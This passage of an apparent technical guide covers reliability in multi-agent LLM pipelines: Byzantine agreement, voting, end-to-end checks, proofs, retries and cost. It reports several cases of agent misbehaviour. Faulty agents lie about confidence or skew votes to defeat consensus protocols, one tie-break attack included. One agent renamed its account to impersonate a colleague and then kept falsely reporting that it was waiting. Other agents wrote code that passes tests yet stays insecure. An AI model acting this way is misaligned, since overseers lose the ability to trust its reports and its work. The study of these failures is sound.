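| A trusted program | Expose the faults and halt | f + 1 | 2 |
| A trusted program | Outvote the faults | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Nobody, with signatures and a known limit on delay | Agree and outvote the faults | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Nobody, without signatures | Agree and outvote the faults | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Nobody, with signatures but no limit on delay | Agree and outvote the faults | 3f + 1 | 4 |

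In every row, f must be at least the number of replicas that err on the same item. If all the replicas make the same mistake, none of the rows helps.

A manager agent that summarises its team's answers isn't a trusted program because, like any other agent, it can misreport an answer. The program that collects the answers should be ordinary code. If its owner worries that the computer running it might fail, they can replicate it using PBFT. This is much easier than replicating the agents, because ordinary code can give the same output every time.

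Even in a pipeline with one owner, an agent may send one number to the drafting agent and a different number to the agent that makes the charts. The simplest remedy is to have each agent write its output once, to a record that all later agents read. A full Byzantine agreement protocol is worth the overhead when no participant will accept a record kept by another, as with agents from competing companies or on an open network.

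### Correct replicas that give different answers

PBFT requires replicas to be deterministic: the same request in the same state must always produce the same result. Even ordinary software can violate this requirement, for example when each replica stamps a file with the time on its own clock. Castro and Liskov suggest that the primary can either propose a value for the other replicas to check or collect proposals from 2f + 1 replicas. In the second case, every replica then applies the same rule to the proposals, such as taking the median.

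When agents extract a figure, they can use the median of their proposals as the agreed value. If at most f of 2f + 1 proposals are faulty, the median can't fall outside the range of the correct ones. This method doesn't work for paragraphs, which have no median, and two correct agents may describe the same fact in different words or give different good reasons for the same conclusion.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol meant to get a committee of agents to agree on meaning. Each agent gives a verdict on a claim and a written reason. The protocol turns the reasons into embeddings and checks whether enough of them lie within 0.65 radians of a central one. It then certifies both the verdict and the meaning, certifies only the verdict, or aborts and reports the cause. An abort is a loud failure, and reporting the cause makes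 it useful.

The embedding-based test of meaning worked badly on free text. A tenth of the honest reasons were more than 0.99 radians from the centre of their group. Misleading reasons written to support the same verdict were typically closer, at 0.58 to 0.85 radians, so no radius could keep the honest reasons and exclude the misleading ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest reasons, the embeddings caught at most 8% of the misleading ones. A simpler comparison of the words used caught 38% to 80%.

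A tighter output schema reduced the spread of the honest answers about twentyfold and left the misleading ones as far out as before. For a pipeline, this suggests having replicas agree on a few fixed fields, such as a figure, its unit and its page number, and letting one agent write the prose from them.

Xu and colleagues also found a way to defeat their own protocol. Of eight honest agents, five judged the evidence insufficient and three supported the claim. Two faulty agents voted with the three, creating a tie. The published tie-break rule favoured support, so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. A four-line code change fixed this by preventing the protocol from committing on a tie. This is a good argument for halting on ties in any vote, since a fixed tie-break rule lets an attacker work out exactly how many votes are enough.

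In PBFT, a correct replica never revises a decision after committing to it, whereas language model agents tend to change their answers after reading each other's reasoning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that all the agents may therefore agree in one round by coincidence and disagree in the next.

### Agents that negotiate an agreement

A developer might skip the protocol and tell the agents to talk until they agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (March 2026) with a very easy task. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of the starting numbers. In each round, every agent sent all the others a number and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

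With no faulty agents, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Most of the failures were timeouts, which are loud because the program running the game can detect that no decision came. The agents lost liveness but seldom settled on a bad value, even when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so the experiment did not test what makes the generals' problem hard, which is that a traitor can tell different recipients different things.

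The two models were small and came from one family, and the gap between them suggests that larger models would do better. Still, when no agents were faulty, a few lines of code could have solved the problem in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The classical theorems guarantee that a suitable procedure exists, but agents benefit only if they follow one.

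Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, show that a little code can help a lot. They gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B and added malicious agents that pushed for very high or very low numbers. The honest agents often failed to agree, even when they made up well over two thirds of the group. The researchers then added a filter that removed the few highest and few lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest, and agreement rose to about 100%.

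In one test, the filter always removed six numbers from each end:

| Malicious agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs. With no malicious agents, the filter left just 3 of the 15 numbers, so the code had largely determined the outcome before the models received any input.

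The filter kept working even when malicious agents exceeded a third of the group, but Anand and Pappas explain that it worked because these agents sent extreme numbers, which the filter removes. An attacker could evade it by choosing numbers within the honest agents' range. The task also had no right answer. If most replicas misread a filing in the same way, removing the extremes would discard any correct figure far from theirs.

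### Protocols that claim to tolerate more faults

The classical bound holds when faulty agents may do anything. A protocol can tolerate more faulty agents if there are certain things they won't do, or if the other agents can recognise a right answer. Several protocols for language models rely on such assumptions.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report success with six out of seven agents faulty (85.7%). In their confidence-weighted protocol, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The confidence scores come either from asking the model or from a probe of its internal activations.

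The six "Byzantine" agents ran a weaker model than the seventh. In one setup, six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo worked with one GPT-4o-mini, and in the other, six copies of Llama-3-8B worked with one Llama-3.1-8B. None of the Byzantine agents lied about its confidence. The protocol therefore assumes that wrong agents report their confidence honestly and are less confident than the right ones.

The researchers picked ten questions per task that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. When every agent could communicate with all the others, the version that asked for confidence got 90% of the mathematics questions right but only 30% of the safety judgement questions. The version with the probe got 100% on both. In the probe tests, exactly one seventh of the initial answers were right, apparently because the stronger model was always right and the weaker one always wrong. On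 these questions, the stronger model alone would have done as well as the whole group.

Zheng and colleagues had tested their protocol with six weak agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a single dishonest agent, which gave poor answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the four strongest of the seven agents were right 78% of the time before exchanging messages. After the exchange, with all the agents connected, the group got every problem wrong.

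Other designs don't let an agent score itself. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) separate the agents into workers, which answer the question, and evaluators, which score the answers. There is no leader, so a faulty leader can't delay the group. The evaluators exchange their scores through a protocol that prevents a sender from giving conflicting scores to different evaluators. Each evaluator then combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

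Here the faulty agents are malicious. Faulty workers insert advertisements and alter numbers, and faulty evaluators give those workers full marks and honest workers zero. The design tolerates nearly half of each group being faulty because it assumes signatures and a known limit on message delay. It also assumes honest evaluators can recognise a good answer.

The system answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting methods with a leader. However, Jo and Park simulated those methods by assuming that the leader's answer ranked about a third of the way or halfway down the list. The evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were also much stronger than most of the workers, which were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A fairer comparison would be with one evaluator answering the questions alone.

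The system took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of the number of faulty agents, while methods with a leader took longer with each faulty leader. In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a right answer with up to six faulty evaluators and a malicious worker's answer with seven. On the same question, with one faulty evaluator, a wrong answer from an honest worker scored 83.0, close to the winning score of 88.2 and well above a right answer that scored 55.6. Jo and Park acknowledge that the evaluators' scoring was unreliable.

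Lee and colleagues propose a different protocol, in which each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to F of those that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer using the rest. This works on networks where agents are connected to only some of the others, provided no agent has more than F faulty neighbours. The network must also be connected well enough that discarding messages can't split it, which means that in any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent must have F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group.

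This protocol counts both weak and malicious agents as faulty. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one malicious one, so three of the seven were faulty, more than the classical bound allows. The HMMT test replaced the weak agents with malicious ones. The protocol can go beyond the bound because it assumes that an agent can tell which answers are right. Lee and colleagues recognise that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and keep its own mistake. These are the results with all seven agents connected:

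| Test | Strong model | One strong agent, before messages | Group, weighted by confidence | Group, filtered by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| Commonsense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 74% |
| Five commonsense tests | Qwen3-4B | 53% | 38% | 56% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
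| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Filtering clearly protects the group from false confidence, but the evidence that it outperforms a strong agent working alone is weaker. The gains are small and appear only with the Qwen models, and part of the improvement may come from the final majority vote rather than the filtering.

With seven agents and six rounds, the protocol needs 91 model calls per question. In the HMMT test, the four strong agents answered every problem correctly before exchanging any messages. A trusted program that took a majority vote at that point would have scored 100% with seven calls per question.

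## Checking the finished result against its purpose

An agreement protocol can't detect a figure that all the agents got wrong, but an end-to-end check on the finished result might. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) named the idea and explained it with the example of copying a file.

### Copying a file between two computers

Suppose a program copies a file from computer A to computer B. It reads the file from A's disk, splits it into packets and sends them over a network. Computer B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. A disk could return wrong data, a program could copy the data incorrectly, memory could briefly malfunction, the network could lose or alter a packet, and either computer could crash halfway through.

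A designer could protect each step separately, but this would take a lot of work and require every program involved to be correct, including those other people wrote. Saltzer and colleagues propose a simpler method. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the program declares the transfer complete. Otherwise, it starts again.

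This one check covers every step, including failures the designer never thought of. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the dangers, so the program would still need the final check. B reads the file from the disk because a check on the copy in memory would miss an error in writing it.

Checks along the way are still useful because they save effort. If the network loses one packet in a hundred and nothing resends it, a 100-packet file arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a 500-packet file less than 1% of the time. Resending lost packets makes the first attempt much more likely to succeed, but only the final check can establish that the file arrived intact.

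Programmers at MIT assumed that transfers over their network were reliable because it verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway computer to the next. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. It gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

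Confirming that a message arrived doesn't replace a final check. The ARPANET, an early computer network, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving program had acted on the message. A status code of 200 in a pipeline has the same limitation.

A copied file is unusually easy to check because it must match the original, which is still available. A pipeline that writes reports has no finished original to compare with, so someone has to define what a correct report would be and find evidence to check it against that the agents didn't produce.

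The owner also has to decide where the check starts and ends. In the ten-thousand-document example, it starts with the filing at its official source and ends with the page a reader sees. Comparing the draft with the extraction agent's notes would cover only the steps between the two and miss any error already in the notes.

### One final check on ten thousand documents

In the example, each of the five stages introduces an error into 2% of the correct documents it receives, which leaves 9,039 correct and 961 wrong at the end. Suppose a final check misses 20% of the wrong documents and stops 1% of the correct ones, the same rates assumed in the earlier example with a check at every stage.

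| Arrangement | Right | Silently wrong | Wrong, halted | Right, halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 9,039 | 961 | 0 | 0 |
| One final check | 8,949 | 192 | 769 | 90 |
| A check at every stage | 8,596 | 188 | 754 | 462 |

The single check lets through almost the same number of errors as the five stage checks but halts 859 documents instead of about 1,215. It halts fewer correct documents because each is checked once rather than five times, which leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

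The comparison somewhat favours the final check, because errors can become harder to find as text passes through a pipeline. In the final report, Singh and Pawar's number matcher recognised 67.1% of the planted errors. If the final check caught only that share of the wrong documents, about 316 would get through.

A final check also finds errors late. A document that goes wrong at retrieval still passes through four more stages, and in total the pipeline would spend about 1,960 of its 50,000 stage runs (4%) on documents that were already wrong. The waste can be much larger when an agent carries out a long task as one run. In the failed runs Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run.

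The alarm also doesn't show where the fault is. In the example, each of the five stages contributes between 184 and 200 errors, so the owner would have little idea where to start looking. Reading the record of a run may not reveal the source either. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the failure to an earlier step than the one human annotators marked as decisive, though the two labels were defined slightly differently.

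The most serious limitation is that a check can't undo an action. The last stage in the example publishes the document, so if the check runs afterwards, readers may already have seen the 769 wrong documents it catches. If it runs before publication, it can't catch errors that publishing adds. It would miss 155 of the 776 documents already wrong, and publishing would spoil another 183, so 338 would be silently wrong, compared with 192 if the check ran after publication.

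It is better to publish in two steps. The agent first puts the finished page where only the check can read it, and ordinary code then makes the page public if it passes. The owner can hold back an email or a payment order in the same way, although nobody can confirm that the bank carried out the order until after it is sent.

Redoing a task after an irreversible action is risky too. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restarted from a saved state can repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary programs prevent this by attaching a key to each request, which lets the receiver recognise a repeat. But an agent writes its request from scratch each time, so keys calculated from the two requests may not match.

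### Reading back the real state

A final check is more likely to repeat the agents' mistakes if it shares their information or their way of reasoning. The table ranks five kinds of check, starting with the one that usually shares the least with the agents.

| Check | What decides the result | What it may share with the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back the real state | A database, file system or live page | The tool or query used to read it |
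| Running tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | An agent's understanding of the task, if it wrote the tests |
| Machine-checked proof | A small proof-checking program | The specification |
| Human review | A person | The text and evidence that the agents supplied |
| Another model's judgement | A language model | The evidence, and probably much of the training data |

This order is approximate. A careful person with the original filing could easily be a better check than a test an agent wrote for its own code.

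Reading back the state means checking what an agent changed instead of relying on its account of the change. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

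Two simple commands, one listing the folder and one requesting a page from the server, would have shown that the job wasn't done. They would not have revealed the renamed account, which the agent never changed back. A thorough check therefore also looks for changes the task didn't require, for example by comparing the list of users before and after.

The check should get the data in a different way than the agent did. For example, rerunning a faulty query on one of the databases that Dip and colleagues tested would return the same inflated total.

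A read-back also checks only whether the system holds the intended record. If an agent misreads Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion and saves that figure correctly, the database will contain exactly what the agent meant to write. Finding the error requires comparing the figure with Boeing's filing.

### Code that passes its tests and is insecure

When a pipeline produces a program, a computer can run it on inputs with known answers. The result doesn't depend on any agent's opinion, but tests cover only the inputs someone chose and the properties someone thought to measure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

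*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (September 2026) examined what functional tests miss about security. The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks involved rewriting insecure code to make it secure, and others involved fixing a known vulnerability in a real project.

A security scanner and a scoring rule then examined the programs that had passed the available functional checks. The rule checked for dangerous combinations, such as user input that could reach a system command. Together they flagged 252 of the 1,030 usable results. A researcher reviewed all 252 by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 partial fixes that still left a plausible way to attack.

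In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, which could let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The program passed because every test input was harmless.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, and in 36 it added one that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, it introduced a new vulnerability, most often in configuration. Multi-agent frameworks tend to produce files that nobody asked for, such as build scripts and settings, and functional tests may never use them. New vulnerabilities made up 36% of the confirmed failures for multi-agent frameworks, compared with 20% for single agents.

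Reviewer agents rarely caught the problem. In one case, the planning agent left out the requirement that the program only open files in a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it did everything the plan required. The reviewer should have checked the code against the program's purpose instead.

The 170 failures amount to 16.5% of the results. That share could differ a good deal elsewhere, because the researchers chose some of the later tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and they used one small model that is now old. They may also have missed weaknesses that neither the scanner nor the scoring rule flagged. The functional checks included import and structure checks and any tests that came with the task, so more demanding tests might have caught some of the failures.

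The problem extends beyond security. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's unstated rules, which rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that pays every invoice twice may never crash. Before a test can check for this, someone has to write down that each invoice should be paid once, preferably not the agent that wrote the program.

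### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input, not just a selection. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a model of how the computer behaves. A language model can then write the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the language model can try again.

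Formgal verification of software used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The proofs concern 239 small programs written for fuzz testing, which means running software on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Even a billion inputs would be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each program will finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code).

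The guarantee doesn't establish that the output is right. A library that read every negative number as positive could still satisfy it. It also doesn't cover larger inputs or any part of a library that the 239 programs don't use. It applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it could fail if the real machine behaves differently from the model.

A more complete specification lets a proof cover more of a program's purpose. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that the people exchanging messages are who they claim to be. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a proof checker verifies them. But people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine model. A mistake there could leave the software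 insecure even though every proof is valid.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about developers who have a model write both the specification and the proof. This is a good way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying specifications need expert attention, but their reasoning holds anyway. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes that misunderstanding into the specification, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong property.

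In a document pipeline, a proof would suit the calculation stage best. It could show that a program computes the yearly rise correctly from any two figures. But if the program received the wrong figure of $71.2 billion, it would still report a rise of 8.3%.

### Reviews by people and by other models

A human reviewer knows things that the agents don't and probably makes different mistakes. But a reviewer who sees only the finished report can check only whether the text is consistent, like the Reviewer agent in the Boeing example. The owners of the damaged files at MIT could correct them because they had printed copies that had never passed through the faulty gateway. Likewise, a human reviewer needs the original filing to compare with the report.

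Few owners can fully review every document. With the assumed final check, about 2.1% of the delivered documents are wrong, so a careful review of 200 would typically find about four. The review wouldn't catch most of the errors, but the owner could use it to estimate how many the automatic check is missing.

Another model's judgement comes last because models share many of their errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed eight model judges that had graded answers by Llama-3.1-70B. At least six of the eight accepted a third of its 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

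Using more judges didn't help much on those problems. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On the science questions in GPQA, the larger panel accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A pipeline's owner therefore has to test a panel on the pipeline's own work before paying for it.

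### Retrying until the check passes

When a check rejects a document, the pipeline can redo the work. This recovers correct documents that the check rejected by mistake, and it gives the agents another chance at the wrong ones. But it can't make an accepted document more trustworthy.

Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, m the check's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. If every attempt has the same chances, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is:

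(1 − p) · m / [p · (1 − f) + (1 − p) · m]

In the example, p is 0.904, m is 0.2 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.0192/0.9141, or about 2.1%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If the pipeline redoes every halted document until it passes, all 10,000 get through and 210 of them are wrong, compared with 192 after a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues identified this limit in 2024. They also found that the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts. A model solves the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

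To see how serious this could become, suppose the same 961 documents in the example go wrong on every attempt, and the check has an independent 20% chance of missing each new wrong version.

| Attempts allowed | Silently wrong, all documents equally hard | Silently wrong, same 961 always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 209 | 346 |
| 3 | 210 | 469 |
| 5 | 210 | 646 |
| 10 | 210 | 858 |

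In the last column, enough retries would let through all 961 wrong documents. Even the second attempt would add more wrong documents (about 154) than right ones (about 89). If the agents produced exactly the same wrong output each time and the check were ordinary code, the number of wrong documents let through would stay at 192. But language models often vary their wording, and a model judge may give a different verdict on a second reading.

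Real tasks usually vary in difficulty. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B solves problems from a well-known mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm an error does. Stroebl and colleagues scored accepting a correct program as a gain of 1 and varied the penalty for accepting a wrong one. When the penalty was 4, none of the four models they tested benefited from more than five attempts, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task. They tested Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models on writing short programs, so the exact numbers won't apply to other work.

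Saltzer and colleagues suggest treating two or more failures on the same file as a sign that part of the system needs repair. A similar rule would suit a pipeline. In the example, one retry reduces the halted documents from 859 to about 74 if all documents are equally hard, but only to about 616 if the same ones always fail. If many are still halted after one retry, the owner should probably look for a shared cause instead of trying again.

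Changing the model can also change the share of wrong results that the check misses. In test results for 17 models, Iyengar found that wrong programs by more capable models were more likely to pass. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models had more wrong programs among the accepted ones, because weaker models write many more wrong programs in the first place. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every right program. With miss rates of 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

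An upgrade could therefore help less than expected. If a better model reduced the errors at each stage from 2% to 1%, about 490 documents would go wrong instead of 961. But if the remaining errors were subtler and the miss rate doubled to 40%, 196 would still get through, slightly more than before. For checks that give a score, Iyengar found that the difference between a weaker and a stronger model disappeared when the pass mark for each was set so that 90% of its right answers passed. A test that only passes or fails a program can't be adjusted this way.

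The limit on retries doesn't apply to proof checkers. Their miss rate is effectively zero, so the formula gives zero wrong outputs however many attempts the model needs. However, an output that passes the checker can still fail to serve its purpose if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

### Work without a reliable final check

Every check so far requires someone to define a correct result. For much of the work people give language models, nobody can do this precisely. For example, a report on a company could get every figure right and still mislead readers by dwelling on a minor cost and leaving out a major lawsuit.

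Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Recent tests by the evaluator METR give this some support. Models kept improving rapidly at coding but did worse at tasks that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to doubt them as judges of open-ended work.

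One likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run some code, and much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Without a reliable check, it is harder both to train models on open-ended work and to catch their mistakes afterwards. METR's tasks are more demanding than most business writing, though, so a drafting stage may do better than these results suggest.

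Even a weak check can reduce the share of wrong documents delivered. Suppose the only final check in the example were a model judge that missed 60% of the wrong documents and stopped 10% of the right ones. These rates are also assumed. The share of wrong documents among those delivered would fall from 9.6% to 6.6%, leaving 576 silent errors. The judge would stop about 1,288 documents, 70% of which would be right.

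The owner might not know the check's miss rate. The owner can measure how often a check misses wrong figures by planting some in a report. But to plant bad judgements, someone first has to decide what counts as bad, and experts may disagree. If they do, the measured rate will depend on which experts the owner asked.

Most open-ended work contains parts that a program can check. In a company report, for example, it can compare the figures, dates and quotations with the filings. A person has to judge whether the report emphasises the right things. If nobody does, the pipeline should mark the conclusions as unchecked when it delivers the report.

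## What each safeguard costs and where to put it

Every safeguard that uses a model adds calls, and every halt takes somebody's time. The table compares the safeguards on the ten-thousand-document example, using the rates assumed there. It does not subtract the calls saved when a document is halted. "Half shared" means that half of each replica's errors are common to all the replicas at that stage.

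| Safeguard | Model calls per document | Silently wrong | Halted | Extra calls per silent error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 961 | 0 | |
| One final check | 6 | 192 | 859 | 13 |
| A check at every stage | 10 | 188 | 1,215 | 65 |
| Two compared, independent errors | 10 | 18 | 1,811 | 53 |
| Two compared, half shared | 10 | 476 | 932 | 103 |
| Three voting, independent errors | 15 | 59 | 0 | 111 |
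| Three voting, half shared | 15 | 505 | 0 | 219 |
| Four Byzantine replicas, independent errors | 20, plus messages | 59 | 0 | 166 |
| Four Byzantine replicas, half shared | 20, plus messages | 505 | 0 | 329 |

The final check uses by far the fewest model calls per error avoided, provided that it really misses only 20% of wrong documents. If replicas share half of their errors, they use roughly twice as many calls per error avoided. A longer pipeline doesn't necessarily need many more replicas at each stage, since MAKER's total cost grew only slightly faster than the number of steps. Checks run by ordinary code add no model calls.

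### What a model call costs

Calls vary greatly in size. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a deployment of GLM-5.3 in which the median request had 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens and produced 200 to 500 output tokens, so nearly all the tokens were input. A replica has to read all of that input again, and so does a checker that needs the whole filing. A checker that gets only a figure and the sentence it came from reads much less, which is another reason for an extraction stage to attach its source sentences.

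Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) describes research in which agents' coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code, largely because the agent reread everything so far before each action. The researchers found the totals very hard to predict, so an owner should measure a safeguard's token use on a small batch before adopting it.

Using several agents adds further cost. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Checking can account for much of the total. *Tokenomics* (Salim, 2026) reports preliminary results in which code review used 59.4% of the tokens, on average, in a multi-agent system that writes software.

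In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a design with separate planning and verification used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The worst runs used far more tokens. With the small model GLM-4-9B, one run in twenty used about 355,000 or more, as the verifier repeatedly blocked the work and the agent revised it.

Extra tokens don't always improve answers. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested ways of making predictions from clinical notes with Llama-3.1-70B. A single agent used about 1,900 tokens per note and a majority vote about 6,300. Repeated sampling from the same prompt used about 19,000 and was barely more accurate than the single agent.

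### The Google and MIT comparison

The largest controlled comparison of agent arrangements comes from researchers at Google and MIT, who first posted it in December 2025. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks covering web browsing, financial analysis, planning, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied errors on the leaderboards.) They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in five arrangements:

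| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised, agents debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised, one agent directs the others | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid of the last two | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

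The paper describes the overheads as extra tokens, but they are best read as extra turns, because they match the increase in turns exactly and the paper also states that all the systems had equal token budgets.

On average, the extra agents brought almost no gain, but results varied widely between tasks. Centralised teams raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research separate topics at the same time. In a planning task where each step depended on the last, independent agents lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%. The best-supported finding is that extra agents help little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A stage already right 98% of the time is far above that level, so having a team discuss its work would probably add little. A check might still be worthwhile, because the study measured completed tasks and not silent errors.

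Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from the tokens in records of the runs, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The factors can't be ratios of the teams' failure rates to that of single agents, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and even doubling that would exceed 100%. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, they put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply about 1.18 for independent agents and about 1.0 for the other teams.

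The factors also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other properties of the system and task (p = 0.658). Their interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant before a correction for testing 19 coefficients (p = 0.022), but not after. Each arrangement had one fixed factor for all six benchmarks, which makes the factor's effect very hard to separate from the arrangement's other effects, so these results don't show that the spread of errors is harmless.

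Nor are the independent agents' poor results evidence against comparing or voting. A program simply joined their outputs together, without looking for disagreements.

### Where errors enter and what could reach them

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for controls that could have stopped real failures. Claude filled in 38 fields for each of their 95 failed runs, including where the first error that led to the failure had entered. Most of the runs were of agents answering questions.

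Thirteen errors entered during task setup, 24 during planning and 34 while agents carried out the plan. Only 24 entered later, while agents interpreted results, checked, recovered or finished. The most common kind was a bad decision made with adequate information (40 runs), followed by an invented fact or result (25).

Claude then judged which controls could have reached each error, and which would have been the most direct:

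| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the real state | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Sources required for stored claims | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

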